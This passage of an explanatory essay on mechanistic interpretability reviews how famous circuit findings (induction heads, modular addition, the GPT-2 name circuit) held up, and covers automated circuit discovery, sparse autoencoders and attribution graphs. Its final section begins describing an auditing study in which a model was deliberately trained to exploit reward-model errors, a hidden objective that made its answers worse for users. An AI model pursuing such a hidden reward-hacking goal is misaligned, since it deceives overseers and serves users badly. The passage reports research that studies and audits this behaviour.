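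Induction heads could still matter during training. In the models whose training Yin and Steinhardt could follow, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, while none changed the other way. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. Testing this would require stopping induction heads from forming and seeing whether function-vector heads still appear, because removing heads from a finished model can't settle the question.

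### Clocks, pizzas and other groups

The modular-addition network had the most complete explanation of the four, which made it a good place to test universality. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. A standard transformer appeared to use the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues called the Clock. A transformer with attention fixed regardless of the input appeared to use a different algorithm, which they called the Pizza.

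Both algorithms start by placing the numbers on a circle. The Pizza then takes the midpoint between the two inputs, which lies inside the circle:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(E_a + E_b) = \cos\!\big(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\big)\Big(\cos\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

Here $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the positions of the two numbers. The line from the centre through the midpoint depends only on their sum, so the network can read the answer from it. The score for each candidate answer $c$ comes out as

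$$\big|\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\big)\big|\,\cos\!\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big).$$

The Pizza formula is the Clock formula multiplied by an extra factor, which makes the network's output less certain when the inputs are far apart on the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so one circle can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. The network compensates by using several circles with different frequencies. The Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues studied got 32.8 per cent of sums right with a single circle and 91.4 per cent with three. The Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the output of each isolated circle, compared with about 75 per cent for the Clock formula.

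They then gradually increased attention from fixed to normal, and saw a sharp switch from Pizza to Clock. Wider networks switched later. A small change in design seemed to produce a different algorithm, and nobody could have detected this from the answers. Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks, and 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, passed a strict test for representing numbers on circles. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the team left for later study.

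This looked like a counterexample to universality on about the simplest task available, but Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues disputed it in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025). They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, trained hundreds more, and analysed all the neurons that share a frequency as a group instead of one at a time. In both downloaded networks, two directions captured more than 99 per cent of the variation in the input to such a group, and the inputs formed the same disc when plotted along those directions. Adding two positions on a circle, as the Pizza does, produces that disc. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

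A fourth design, which kept the two inputs separate at the start, formed a doughnut-shaped surface. The disc is a flattened version of it, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that all the designs belong to one family. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes what they have in common as an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which can identify a number from a few remainders. Neurons with frequency 15, for example, respond to numbers about four apart, because 59/15 is 3.93. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a roughly evenly spaced set, and the right answer is in all of them.

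If this is correct, universality has more support than it seemed to have in 2023, but part of the original explanation has less. The circles, the handful of frequencies and the waves that peak together at the right answer remain part of the explanation, but the network probably doesn't multiply sines and cosines in the middle step to get the angle of the sum. The Pizza account was also incomplete. Zhong and colleagues had checked what the MLP layer does by trying every input, but they hadn't explained how its neurons do it. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) took up that question more than a year later.

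Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the explanation to other groups. It proposed that a network represents each operation as a matrix, multiplies the matrices and compares the product with each possible answer. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, so this method reduces to the Clock. The method explained 95 to 99 per cent of the variance in the output for addition modulo 113 and 118, but only 46 to 68 per cent in three runs for the symmetries of a 59-sided polygon.

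*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) interprets similar networks differently. A coset is a family of related operations, such as all the ways to shuffle five cards that put the second card on top. In this account, the network identifies which of several families the answer belongs to, much as the addition network narrows down a sum. The networks were tiny and both teams could inspect every weight, so lack of access doesn't explain why their accounts differ. They may partly be describing the same computation at different levels. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) addresses when two explanations count as the same. It notes that strict definitions of equivalence are hard to apply to partial or imperfect explanations, which most existing ones are.

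### What the name circuit's 87 per cent measured

Wang and colleagues' circuit kept 87 per cent of GPT-2 small's preference for the right name. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the same circuit but varied the test. They neutralised either whole heads or single connections, substituting average activations or activations from one altered sentence, at selected words or at every word. The share kept, called faithfulness, could rise above 100 per cent or fall below zero depending on these choices. A score above 100 per cent means the circuit alone prefers the right name more strongly than the full model does. The test that best matched the original hypothesis gave a typical score well over 100 per cent.

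A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on how the results are averaged. Suppose the full model favours the right name by 4 on one prompt and by 0.1 on another, and the circuit favours it by 3 and 0.5. Averaging first and then dividing gives a faithfulness of 85 per cent, while calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 288 per cent. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which hides how much the circuit varies. Miller and colleagues found that the percentages varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

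Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because different tests measure different things. Setting activations to zero removes even the information that a name should come next, whereas averaging them over similar sentences keeps it. Miller and colleagues showed the effect in tiny transformers compiled from written programs, so the true mechanism was known. One connection carried only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input, so it belongs in the circuit under zero ablation but not when researchers swap activations between inputs. Three automatic search methods had seemed to make mistakes on these models, but all three recovered the circuit perfectly once the search and the answer key used the same kind of ablation. A faithfulness score can therefore be informative, but only when reported with the method used to compute it.

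Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied the same test to altered sentences. They added "Mary was happy" before John gives away the drink, so that both names repeat, and in a harder version they also added "Mary sat on a bench". The published algorithm should fail on such sentences, but Wang and colleagues had tried them only on the full model, not on the circuit alone.

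| Prompt | Full model's preference for "Mary" | Circuit's preference | Faithfulness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

When both names appeared twice, the model favoured "Mary" by a smaller margin, but still ranked it above the other name about 89 per cent of the time. The circuit that was supposed to explain the model did better on these prompts than the model itself.

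Nainani and colleagues traced this to the test itself, which in effect supplied the answer. To run the circuit alone, they had to neutralise every path outside it. This left the second "John" as the only word with a path to the heads that detect repeated names, so those heads always flagged "John" and the circuit never predicted it. In the full model, one of the S-inhibition heads divided its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John".

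Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits for the changed sentences. Both new circuits used all the heads of the original and shared 92 and 85 per cent of its connections, and most of the additions let in information about the other name. They take this as a sign that the circuit generalises surprisingly well, which is fair for the list of heads. But the three-step account of crossing out names doesn't explain how the model succeeds on these sentences, and a researcher who relied on it would have predicted that the model would fail.

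### Does a behaviour have one circuit?

All these tests assume that there is a correct circuit to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example in which the usual tests can't identify it. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal parts, A and B, and outputs 1 if either part is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the behaviour perfectly, and so does one with only B. The two are the same size, so preferring the smaller circuit doesn't help. Researchers can identify the correct circuit by intervening on one part at a time. If they feed in 0 but force A to 1, the network outputs 1, whereas the circuit with only B outputs 0. Only the circuit with both parts passes every such test.

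Real models seem to have this kind of redundancy too. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave three small language models two-step questions, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. For each question, Yavuz picked 12 influential neurons and overwrote their activations with those from the simpler first step. In 28 of 32 cases, the model switched to preferring the intermediate answer, such as "France". Overwriting 12 random neurons never had this effect. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to change the answer. This happened mostly when the model had been unsure of its original answer, though Yavuz chose the cutoff for "unsure" after seeing some of the results.

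Another experiment in the same paper shows how easily neurons can look meaningful. On questions about capital cities, setting 12 chosen neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with their activations on questions about other capitals also had almost no effect. The neurons were supplying a nearly constant signal that the model needed, and there was no sign that it depended on the country in the question.

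Automated searches for circuits add another source of variation. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, went back to the name task in GPT-2 small and ran searches with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published tools. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers did most of the computation and how widely it was spread. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73 per cent of the time. The most common statement placed the computation mainly in the early layers, and the next most common placed it mainly in the late layers. The typical pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of their connections.

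Mahale also found almost no agreement in how the circuits functioned, although different circuits could have done the same job. Much of the variation came from comparing circuits of very different sizes. Among circuits of equal size, the statements differed 27 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for random circuits, so the searches were finding something real. The result covers only automatic searches on one small model and one task, not the months of manual work behind the original circuit. It is still a problem for anyone who hopes to give a regulator the output of a single run.

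The choice of prompts causes similar problems. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that one common search method finds markedly different circuits when researchers paraphrase the prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) warns of the opposite error, where a search merges several mechanisms into one faithful circuit because the dataset mixes examples that the model handles differently. Using learned features instead of heads doesn't remove the ambiguity, because those features aren't a unique way to divide up a model's activity, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes.

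### Confirmed, narrowed and overturned

| Original finding | Status | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Some neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves | Confirmed | Even a harsh critic accepted it, though the ten neurons may not be ten separate features |
| Induction heads continue repeated sequences | Confirmed | They do so in every model that later teams examined |
| Two simple steps explain what induction heads do | Narrowed | True of repeated random tokens, but only a 35 per cent score on ordinary text |
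| Induction heads drive most in-context learning in large models | Overturned for few-shot learning | Other heads matter far more above a billion parameters |
| The 26 heads matter for the name task | Confirmed | Circuits for altered sentences use all of them again |
| GPT-2 small finds the name by crossing out the repeated one | Narrowed | The model often succeeds when both names repeat |
| The name circuit is 87 per cent faithful | Narrowed | True of one way of testing it |
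| The addition network uses circles and a few frequencies | Confirmed | Later teams found the same ingredients |
| It multiplies waves to get the angle of the sum | Probably overturned | Its neurons seem to work from a simple sum of positions |

The components of the published circuits have held up better than the explanations of what they do. Researchers who re-examine a circuit usually find that its parts exist and matter, but that the original description of them was too simple or applied to too few inputs. A biologist would recognise this as normal progress, which supports the fruit-fly reply. It is less reassuring for an auditor, who needs the description to be right on unfamiliar inputs.

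These re-examinations can't show how typical the famous circuits were, because each started from a published success. To find out, a team would have to choose behaviours at random from ordinary text, decide in advance what would count as an explanation, and report every failure. Mahale did something similar for analysis settings, fixing the rules and drafting an abstract for each possible outcome before running the main experiment.

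## What happened with larger models and messier behaviours?

Wang and colleagues spent months finding a circuit of 26 attention heads in a model that has only 144. Researchers had to work much faster to study larger models or behaviours that had not been chosen for their neatness, and several teams tried from 2023 onwards. Better tools made it much easier to find the parts of a circuit, but explaining what the parts do remained difficult in almost every study.

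### Finding the connections automatically

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues tried to reduce the labour of finding circuits. They noticed that most circuit studies followed the same routine. A researcher picks a behaviour, writes prompts that produce it and chooses a way to measure it. The researcher then decides what to treat as the network's parts, such as attention heads, and runs patching experiments one by one to discard the connections that don't matter. They automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). Redwood's REMIX programme supported the project.

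ACDC starts at the model's output and works backwards. At each component, it takes the incoming connections one at a time and replaces what each carries with what it would carry on an altered prompt that doesn't call for the behaviour. Let $G$ be the full model, $H$ the circuit so far and $H'$ the same circuit without the connection. ACDC permanently removes the connection if

$$D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H') - D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau.$$

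Here $D_{KL}$ measures how much two sets of predictions differ, and $\tau$ is a threshold the researcher chooses. A higher threshold produces a smaller circuit.

One test used sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. Other researchers had already traced the circuit for this task by hand. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 connections. All 68 were in the hand-traced circuit, and they covered all five of its component types.

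ACDC did less well elsewhere. It tended to miss the heads in the name circuit that make "Mary" less likely, because removing them improves the score. It also seemed to fail on two tiny transformers compiled from written programs, because of the mismatch in ablation methods that Miller and colleagues later identified. Conmy and colleagues acknowledged that their answer key might contain errors, since people had found its circuits by hand.

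"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" checked for false discoveries by running ACDC and two rival methods on a "reset" network, which lacked the trained network's ability to continue repeated text. In some settings, the rival methods still produced a subnetwork that scored fairly well, so a good score doesn't guarantee that the network contained a circuit to find.

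ACDC also returns only a list of connections, so a researcher still has to work out what each part computes, which is where the published circuits have held up worst. It needs much more computation on larger models, because it runs the model again for every connection it considers. GPT-2 small has about 9,500 pairs of attention heads in different layers, while Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 80 layers of 64 heads, has about 13 million.

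### Multiple-choice questions in a 70-billion-parameter model

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how it answers multiple-choice questions. They examined how Chinchilla gets from the right answer to the matching letter, but not how it finds the right answer.

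Smaller models in the same family can't do this. A 7-billion-parameter version scored 26 per cent when it had to give a letter, where guessing would score 25, but 32 per cent when the researchers checked which answer text it gave the highest probability. Chinchilla scored 68 and 65 per cent on the same two tests. Researchers therefore can't study some behaviours in a small model first, because small models don't have them.

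Finding the important components was fairly easy. Every head and MLP layer adds its own contribution to the score for each letter, so one run of the model is enough to rank them. Forty-five components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) supplied 80 per cent of the positive contributions. When Lieberum and colleagues copied the outputs of all 45 from a prompt with a different correct letter, Chinchilla mostly switched to that letter.

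The most interesting of these are the "correct letter" heads. Suppose the right answer is C. Earlier heads gather information from the text of answer C and move it to the end of the prompt. The correct letter heads use that information to attend to the label "C" and copy the letter to the output. They need only three directions in their activations to choose between the labels. In a typical head, the four letters form the corners of a tetrahedron in that three-dimensional space.

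The team guessed that these directions mean "first item in the list", "second item" and so on. If so, the same directions should work with other labels. Changing the punctuation made no real difference. But when the team replaced A, B, C and D with random capitals such as O, E, B and P, the three directions recovered only a third to a half of the performance. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The directions apparently carry information about both position in a list and the particular letters A to D. Lieberum and colleagues wrote a short program to describe the heads, but warned that its variable names were only roughly right.

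Much of the circuit also stayed unexplained. The team worked out mainly its last steps, and used only six subjects on which Chinchilla does particularly well. The team also found that a component's direct contribution to the answer poorly predicted the effect of patching it. Patching the two components that contributed most had much smaller effects than expected, and the team had no satisfying explanation.

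The standard tools worked on a model hundreds of times larger than GPT-2 small, so this result doesn't suggest that size alone prevents circuit analysis. The explanation failed on unfamiliar inputs, but so did the simple account of induction heads in a two-layer model.

### Models that compensate for damage

Self-repair is one possible reason for the mismatch in Chinchilla. Wang and colleagues had already seen backup heads take over in GPT-2 small when other heads were disabled. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They named it after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

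The researchers used 1,209 prompts that ask for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they ablate the layer. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. This was unexpected, because ablating a layer should also harm later layers that rely on its output.

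When the researchers removed an attention layer, two changes partly compensated for the loss. A later attention layer often contributed more, and some late MLP layers, which normally push down the leading answer, did so less when that answer had less support. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

Ablation can underrate a layer when later layers compensate for its removal. Suppose one layer adds 10 to the right answer's logit, but later layers restore 7 when a researcher removes it. Ablation will give it a score of 3, so it will look less important than a layer that adds only 4 but has no backup. An automated search that removes the lowest-ranked parts first will make the same mistake. McGrath and colleagues warned that the parts that matter most may be the most likely to have backups.

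Backup layers also make it harder to say which part of the model is responsible for an answer. One layer produces the answer in the intact model, but the backup would produce most of it if that layer were removed. The MLP layers that suppress the leading answer are hard to interpret for a different reason: they respond to what the model is about to output, so a researcher who looks for their meaning in the prompt may find nothing.

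Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout caused the redundancy, but the Hydra model was trained without dropout, so there must be another cause. McGrath and colleagues speculated that training sometimes breaks a component by accident and so favours networks that can compensate, but they didn't test this. Ablation is still informative because the compensation is usually incomplete, and researchers can also measure direct effects. But the Hydra study ablated whole layers on one kind of prompt, and its results couldn't establish what triggers the backups.

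### Facts that follow no rule

The behaviours in these circuits have at least a rough algorithm, such as picking the larger number or finding the letter beside the right answer. Much of a language model's knowledge can't be worked out by a rule like these. For example, the fact that Babe Ruth played baseball can't be derived from his name.

In *Fact Finding* (2023), a series of posts, Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied how Pythia 2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, recalls which sport an athlete plays. The team could describe the circuit in outline. Early layers combine the pieces of the athlete's name, a run of MLP layers turns the name into a direction that represents the sport, and attention in later layers passes the sport on to the answer.

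The team then isolated the middle step, reducing the problem to five MLP layers that take in the pieces of a name and produce the sport. This cut-down model was right 86 per cent of the time on a filtered set of athletes. Although it was small, came from a real language model and did one clearly defined job, the researchers still mostly failed to explain how it worked. They ruled out some simple explanations, such as individual neurons recognising each full name and outputting the sport in a single step, but didn't find a satisfactory one.

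They came to suspect that the task itself was the problem, because looking up a fact, in its pure form, is memorisation. If no rule connects names to sports, the shortest description of what the network does may be the list of names and sports, and the steps in between need not mean anything to a person. Real facts are a little more regular, since some names hint at the sport, but such hints won't explain most of the list.

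This failure may matter less for safety than it seems. An auditor who can read "baseball" from the model's activations after the lookup might not need to know how the network stored it. But this only helps if the auditor can be confident that the lookup does nothing else. Treating five layers as a black box also gives up on the decompiled program Olah had hoped for.

Later work made factual recall look more complicated. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found that models complete sentences such as "The Colosseum is in the country of" by adding up several independent mechanisms. One might favour anything connected with the Colosseum while another favours countries, so the model answers "Italy", which both support. Neither mechanism alone would explain the answer. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (November 2025) still described how models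 store facts as unclear. They built MLP layers to hold facts of their choice instead of reverse-engineering layers produced by training.

### Separating mixed features

Superposition was the obstacle that worried Olah most. Researchers try to undo it with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE takes a layer's activations $h$, rewrites them as a short list of active features, and then tries to rebuild $h$ from that list:

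$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_i \cdot (h - b) + c_i\big), \qquad \hat{h} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i.$$

Each feature $i$ has a direction $e_i$ for detecting it and a direction $d_i$ for writing it back, while $b$ and $c_i$ are constants. Training adjusts all of these to make

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

as small as possible, with each $d_i$ held to a limited length. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises using many features or large values. The dictionary can contain far more features than the layer has neurons, but the penalty keeps most of them at zero on any given token. This suits superposition, which works only when features are rarely active together. Nobody has to tell the SAE what to look for.

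Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. The team found a dictionary of 4,096 features, including features for Arabic script, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. No single neuron corresponded to the Arabic feature, so a researcher inspecting neurons one by one would have missed it. When the team replaced the layer's activations with ones rebuilt from the features, the model kept 79 per cent of the improvement in prediction that the layer normally provides.

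The features also depended on the size of the dictionary. A small dictionary had one base64 feature and a larger one had three, including one that fired mostly on digits. This complicates the claim that features are a network's fundamental units, because the number of units then depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chooses.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) showed that the method works on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest dictionary had 34 million features. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the team forced this feature far above its normal level, Claude described itself as the bridge. Other features responded to insecure code or descriptions of deception, although a feature that responds to text about lying doesn't necessarily show when the model is lying.

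This work made it hard to argue that superposition made large models unreadable. But the dictionaries were incomplete. They left up to 35 per cent of the variance in the activations unexplained, and about 65 per cent of the features in the largest dictionary never fired. Claude could name all of London's boroughs, yet the team found features for only about 60 per cent of them. The team thought that finding every feature might take much more computing power than training the model did.

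The missing part may contain more than noise. SAEs learn common features first because these reduce the average error most. A rare feature can therefore be absent from the dictionary but still control what the model does when it appears. Olah had worried about such features. The error also makes circuits harder to trace, because an explanation that passes through several layers loses some information at each one.

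### From Dallas to Austin

An SAE can show that a model has a feature representing Texas, but not what activated the feature or what the feature then affects. To trace these steps, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a related kind of network called a cross-layer transcoder. It learns to predict the outputs of a model's MLP layers from their inputs, using a few active features at a time, so it can replace those layers.

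The substitute for a small 18-layer model made the same top prediction as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts, after the team had excluded easy tokens and ones the original got wrong. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add the differences between the two models back in as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, and fix attention to what it was in the original. The substitute then gives the same output as the original on that prompt, though it may still compute it differently.

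The researchers can now draw an attribution graph for that prompt. The influence of feature $s$ on feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is how active $s$ is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the combined weight of all the direct paths between them. These influences add up to the input that $t$ receives. A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. An algorithm typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes at the cost of a fifth of the behaviour, but the result often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

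Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a current Anthropic product, using a transcoder with 30 million features. In one example, Claude completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". According to the graph, it does this partly by working out the state and partly by using a memorised link between the two cities. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin", but there is also a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

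The graph describes the substitute model, so the team tested its prediction on Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and Claude named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made Claude give answers that weren't capitals. The team then replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin couldn't explain that answer, so the middle step is real, at least on this prompt.

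Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The figure is informal, because they chose the prompts and judged for themselves what counted as satisfying, but it is valuable because the earlier case studies included no comparable count of failures. They also said that even the successes captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. When the method worked, a trained person could often spot the main mechanism within ten minutes and have the overall picture in an hour or two, although checking it took longer.

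The largest gap in these graphs is attention. The researchers fix attention in advance, so a graph shows what information moved between words but not why the model moved it. In one example, a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", but the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that the word's real role is to direct attention. The same gap would be serious for the name circuit, whose S-inhibition heads work by turning attention away from "John". A graph could show "Mary" moving to the output without showing why the model chose that name.

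### Training models to be easier to read

SAEs and transcoders try to disentangle a model's concepts after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to prevent the entanglement during training. They trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one in 1,000 weights were nonzero. Each neuron then has so few connections that it is hard for the model to spread a concept over many neurons.

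The team wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of quoted text with the right quotation mark. For each task, it searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform the task when the rest of the model was held at its average activations. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well.

The quotation-mark circuit uses nine connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron fires for any opening quotation mark, while another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model predicts. The circuit's main components have 41 connections. Most of these are outside the explanation, but a person could realistically check them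 all.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and a second head detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Averaging is a poor way to count, and the researchers used this weakness to predict mistakes. Extra opening brackets in a comment should make the model close a simple list twice, and a very long nested list should dilute the average until the model closes it only once. Both predictions were right. An auditor would want this kind of result, because the explanation identified inputs on which the model fails, and the failure on long lists also occurred in dense models of similar ability that nobody had analysed.

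However, Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, and they picked ones that looked simple. The bracket circuit's main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the team thought the circuit would be hard to trace without already knowing the task. They could explain only part of the computation in the third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a piece of text. Some nodes also responded to other things in ordinary code.

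The computing power required is a bigger problem. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of the same ability, and the team had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The team doesn't expect anyone to build a leading model this way. As an alternative, it trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. Editing the sparse model's feature for single or double quotation marks then changed what the dense model wrote. The result is preliminary, and a similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect.

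A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial share of the surviving weights can be explained individually, which isn't true of the weights in dense models. It tested one of OpenAI's sparse coding models, a matched sparse and dense pair trained on simple stories, and a dense language model with 70 million parameters. The result strengthens the case that sparse training changes the network itself and doesn't just make it easier to extract a small circuit for a chosen task, but it doesn't reduce the compute that sparse training needs.

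### A network with 432 parameters

Even very small models can be hard to understand fully. In January 2026, Christiano's old organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), published *AlgZoo*, a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task. ARC has most closely studied a family of models that read a list of numbers and report the position of the second-largest. The largest model that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC tried and failed to understand the next one it studied in depth, which has 432.

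Under ARC's demanding definition of understanding, an explanation must provide an estimate of the model's accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without trying examples. ARC judges the estimate in two ways. The first checks whether it is as close to the true accuracy as an estimate from random testing with the same amount of computation. The second, surprise accounting, adds up everything about the model that the explanation treats as coincidence. ARC counts a model as fully understood if this total is no larger than the amount of selection that training needed to produce the model.

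The smallest model that ARC describes has ten parameters and identifies the smaller of two numbers. ARC divided the possible inputs into regions where the model behaves as a linear formula, and checked each region. This analysis of the weights gave an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Random testing would need tens of thousands of examples to be as precise. The 32-parameter model reads three numbers and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. Checking every region was no longer good enough for this model, but ARC found approximate symmetries that reduced the work.

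The 432-parameter model has 16 neurons, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. It has too many regions to check, so ARC looked for features, as researchers do in larger models, and found some. One neuron holds the largest number before the latest one, and another holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that maximum. If the list begins 3, 5, 4, these neurons hold 3 and 2 after the 5, then 5 and 0 after the 4. Three more neurons hold the maximum with certain numbers left out, which is useful because leaving out the largest number makes the second-largest the maximum.

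ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand, which was right 99 per cent of the time. This network doesn't explain the trained one, even though a handmade replacement counted as strong evidence in the work on curve detectors. Most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and ARC couldn't match them to neurons in its own design. It also couldn't say how the small errors in its descriptions add up, so it couldn't derive the 95.3 per cent.

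A small network is easy to search but can still be hard to understand. A researcher can print all 432 numbers on a page and still not know why the model is wrong on one list in 20. ARC argues that because language models can easily do such tasks, understanding its tiny models is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model. That seems right if the goal is a complete account, but it is less clear that a language model would do the task in an equally tangled way. A network with only 16 neurons may have to use each one for several purposes, much as Olah suggested that weak models lack the capacity for clean concepts.

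Partial explanations, such as knowing what five neurons do, can still be useful despite ARC's failure, and few published circuits have had to meet a standard as strict as ARC's. But a safety case that depends on rare failures needs something close to that standard, because it has to account for how often the model goes wrong on inputs that nobody has tried.

### Size, training or the behaviour itself?

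Within ARC's family of models, which have similar tasks and training, the networks got harder to understand as they grew and the lists got longer. But size is a poor guide to how hard different kinds of network are to understand. The network that adds numbers on a clock has 512 ordinary neurons, while the model that ARC failed to understand has 16. Researchers can still describe far more of what the larger network does, though they judged it by an easier standard. Gao and colleagues found that, with the number of nonzero weights held fixed, a larger model was easier to interpret and better at predicting code.

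How densely the parts are connected seems to matter more than how many there are. The five neurons ARC could explain were the ones with few strong connections. The sparse-training experiments are the best evidence, because they compare models that perform equally well and differ mainly in how many weights they use. The 16-fold difference in circuit size shows that some of the difficulty comes from ordinary training rather than from the task.

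How well a model can be explained also depends on the behaviour, since the same model can be easy to explain on one prompt and baffling on another. Gao and colleagues could trace how a model handles quotation marks through nine connections, but could only partly explain how a similar model keeps track of a variable. Attribution graphs were satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a single network with one set of weights. Better training might make more of the remaining behaviours readable, but Gao and colleagues allow that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. Recalling an athlete's sport may be a mild example, because the sport can't be worked out from the name, however the model is trained.

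## Has understanding mechanisms paid off for safety so far?

A safety team may not need to understand a network completely, so the failures with small models don't settle whether interpretability is useful. In 2019, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* listed four ways that understanding models could improve safety: auditing them before release, designing them deliberately, giving them feedback on how they reach their answers, and using them as microscopes for studying the world. Auditing has produced the most evidence, some of it from commercial models.

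Most of this evidence doesn't involve circuits. Researchers can find a direction in a model's activations that tracks some property, and use it to detect or change behaviour, without knowing how the model computes that property. These successes support the hope that looking inside models will make them safer, but they give much less support to the kind of reverse engineering that made the four canonical circuits famous.

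### A planted goal and four teams of auditors

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, ran something close to Olah's auditing game on a language model. They first trained the model on invented documents about errors in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One supposed error was that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these errors. After this training, the model gave answers that a reward model would supposedly score highly, even when they were worse for the user, and it also exploited errors it had only read about.

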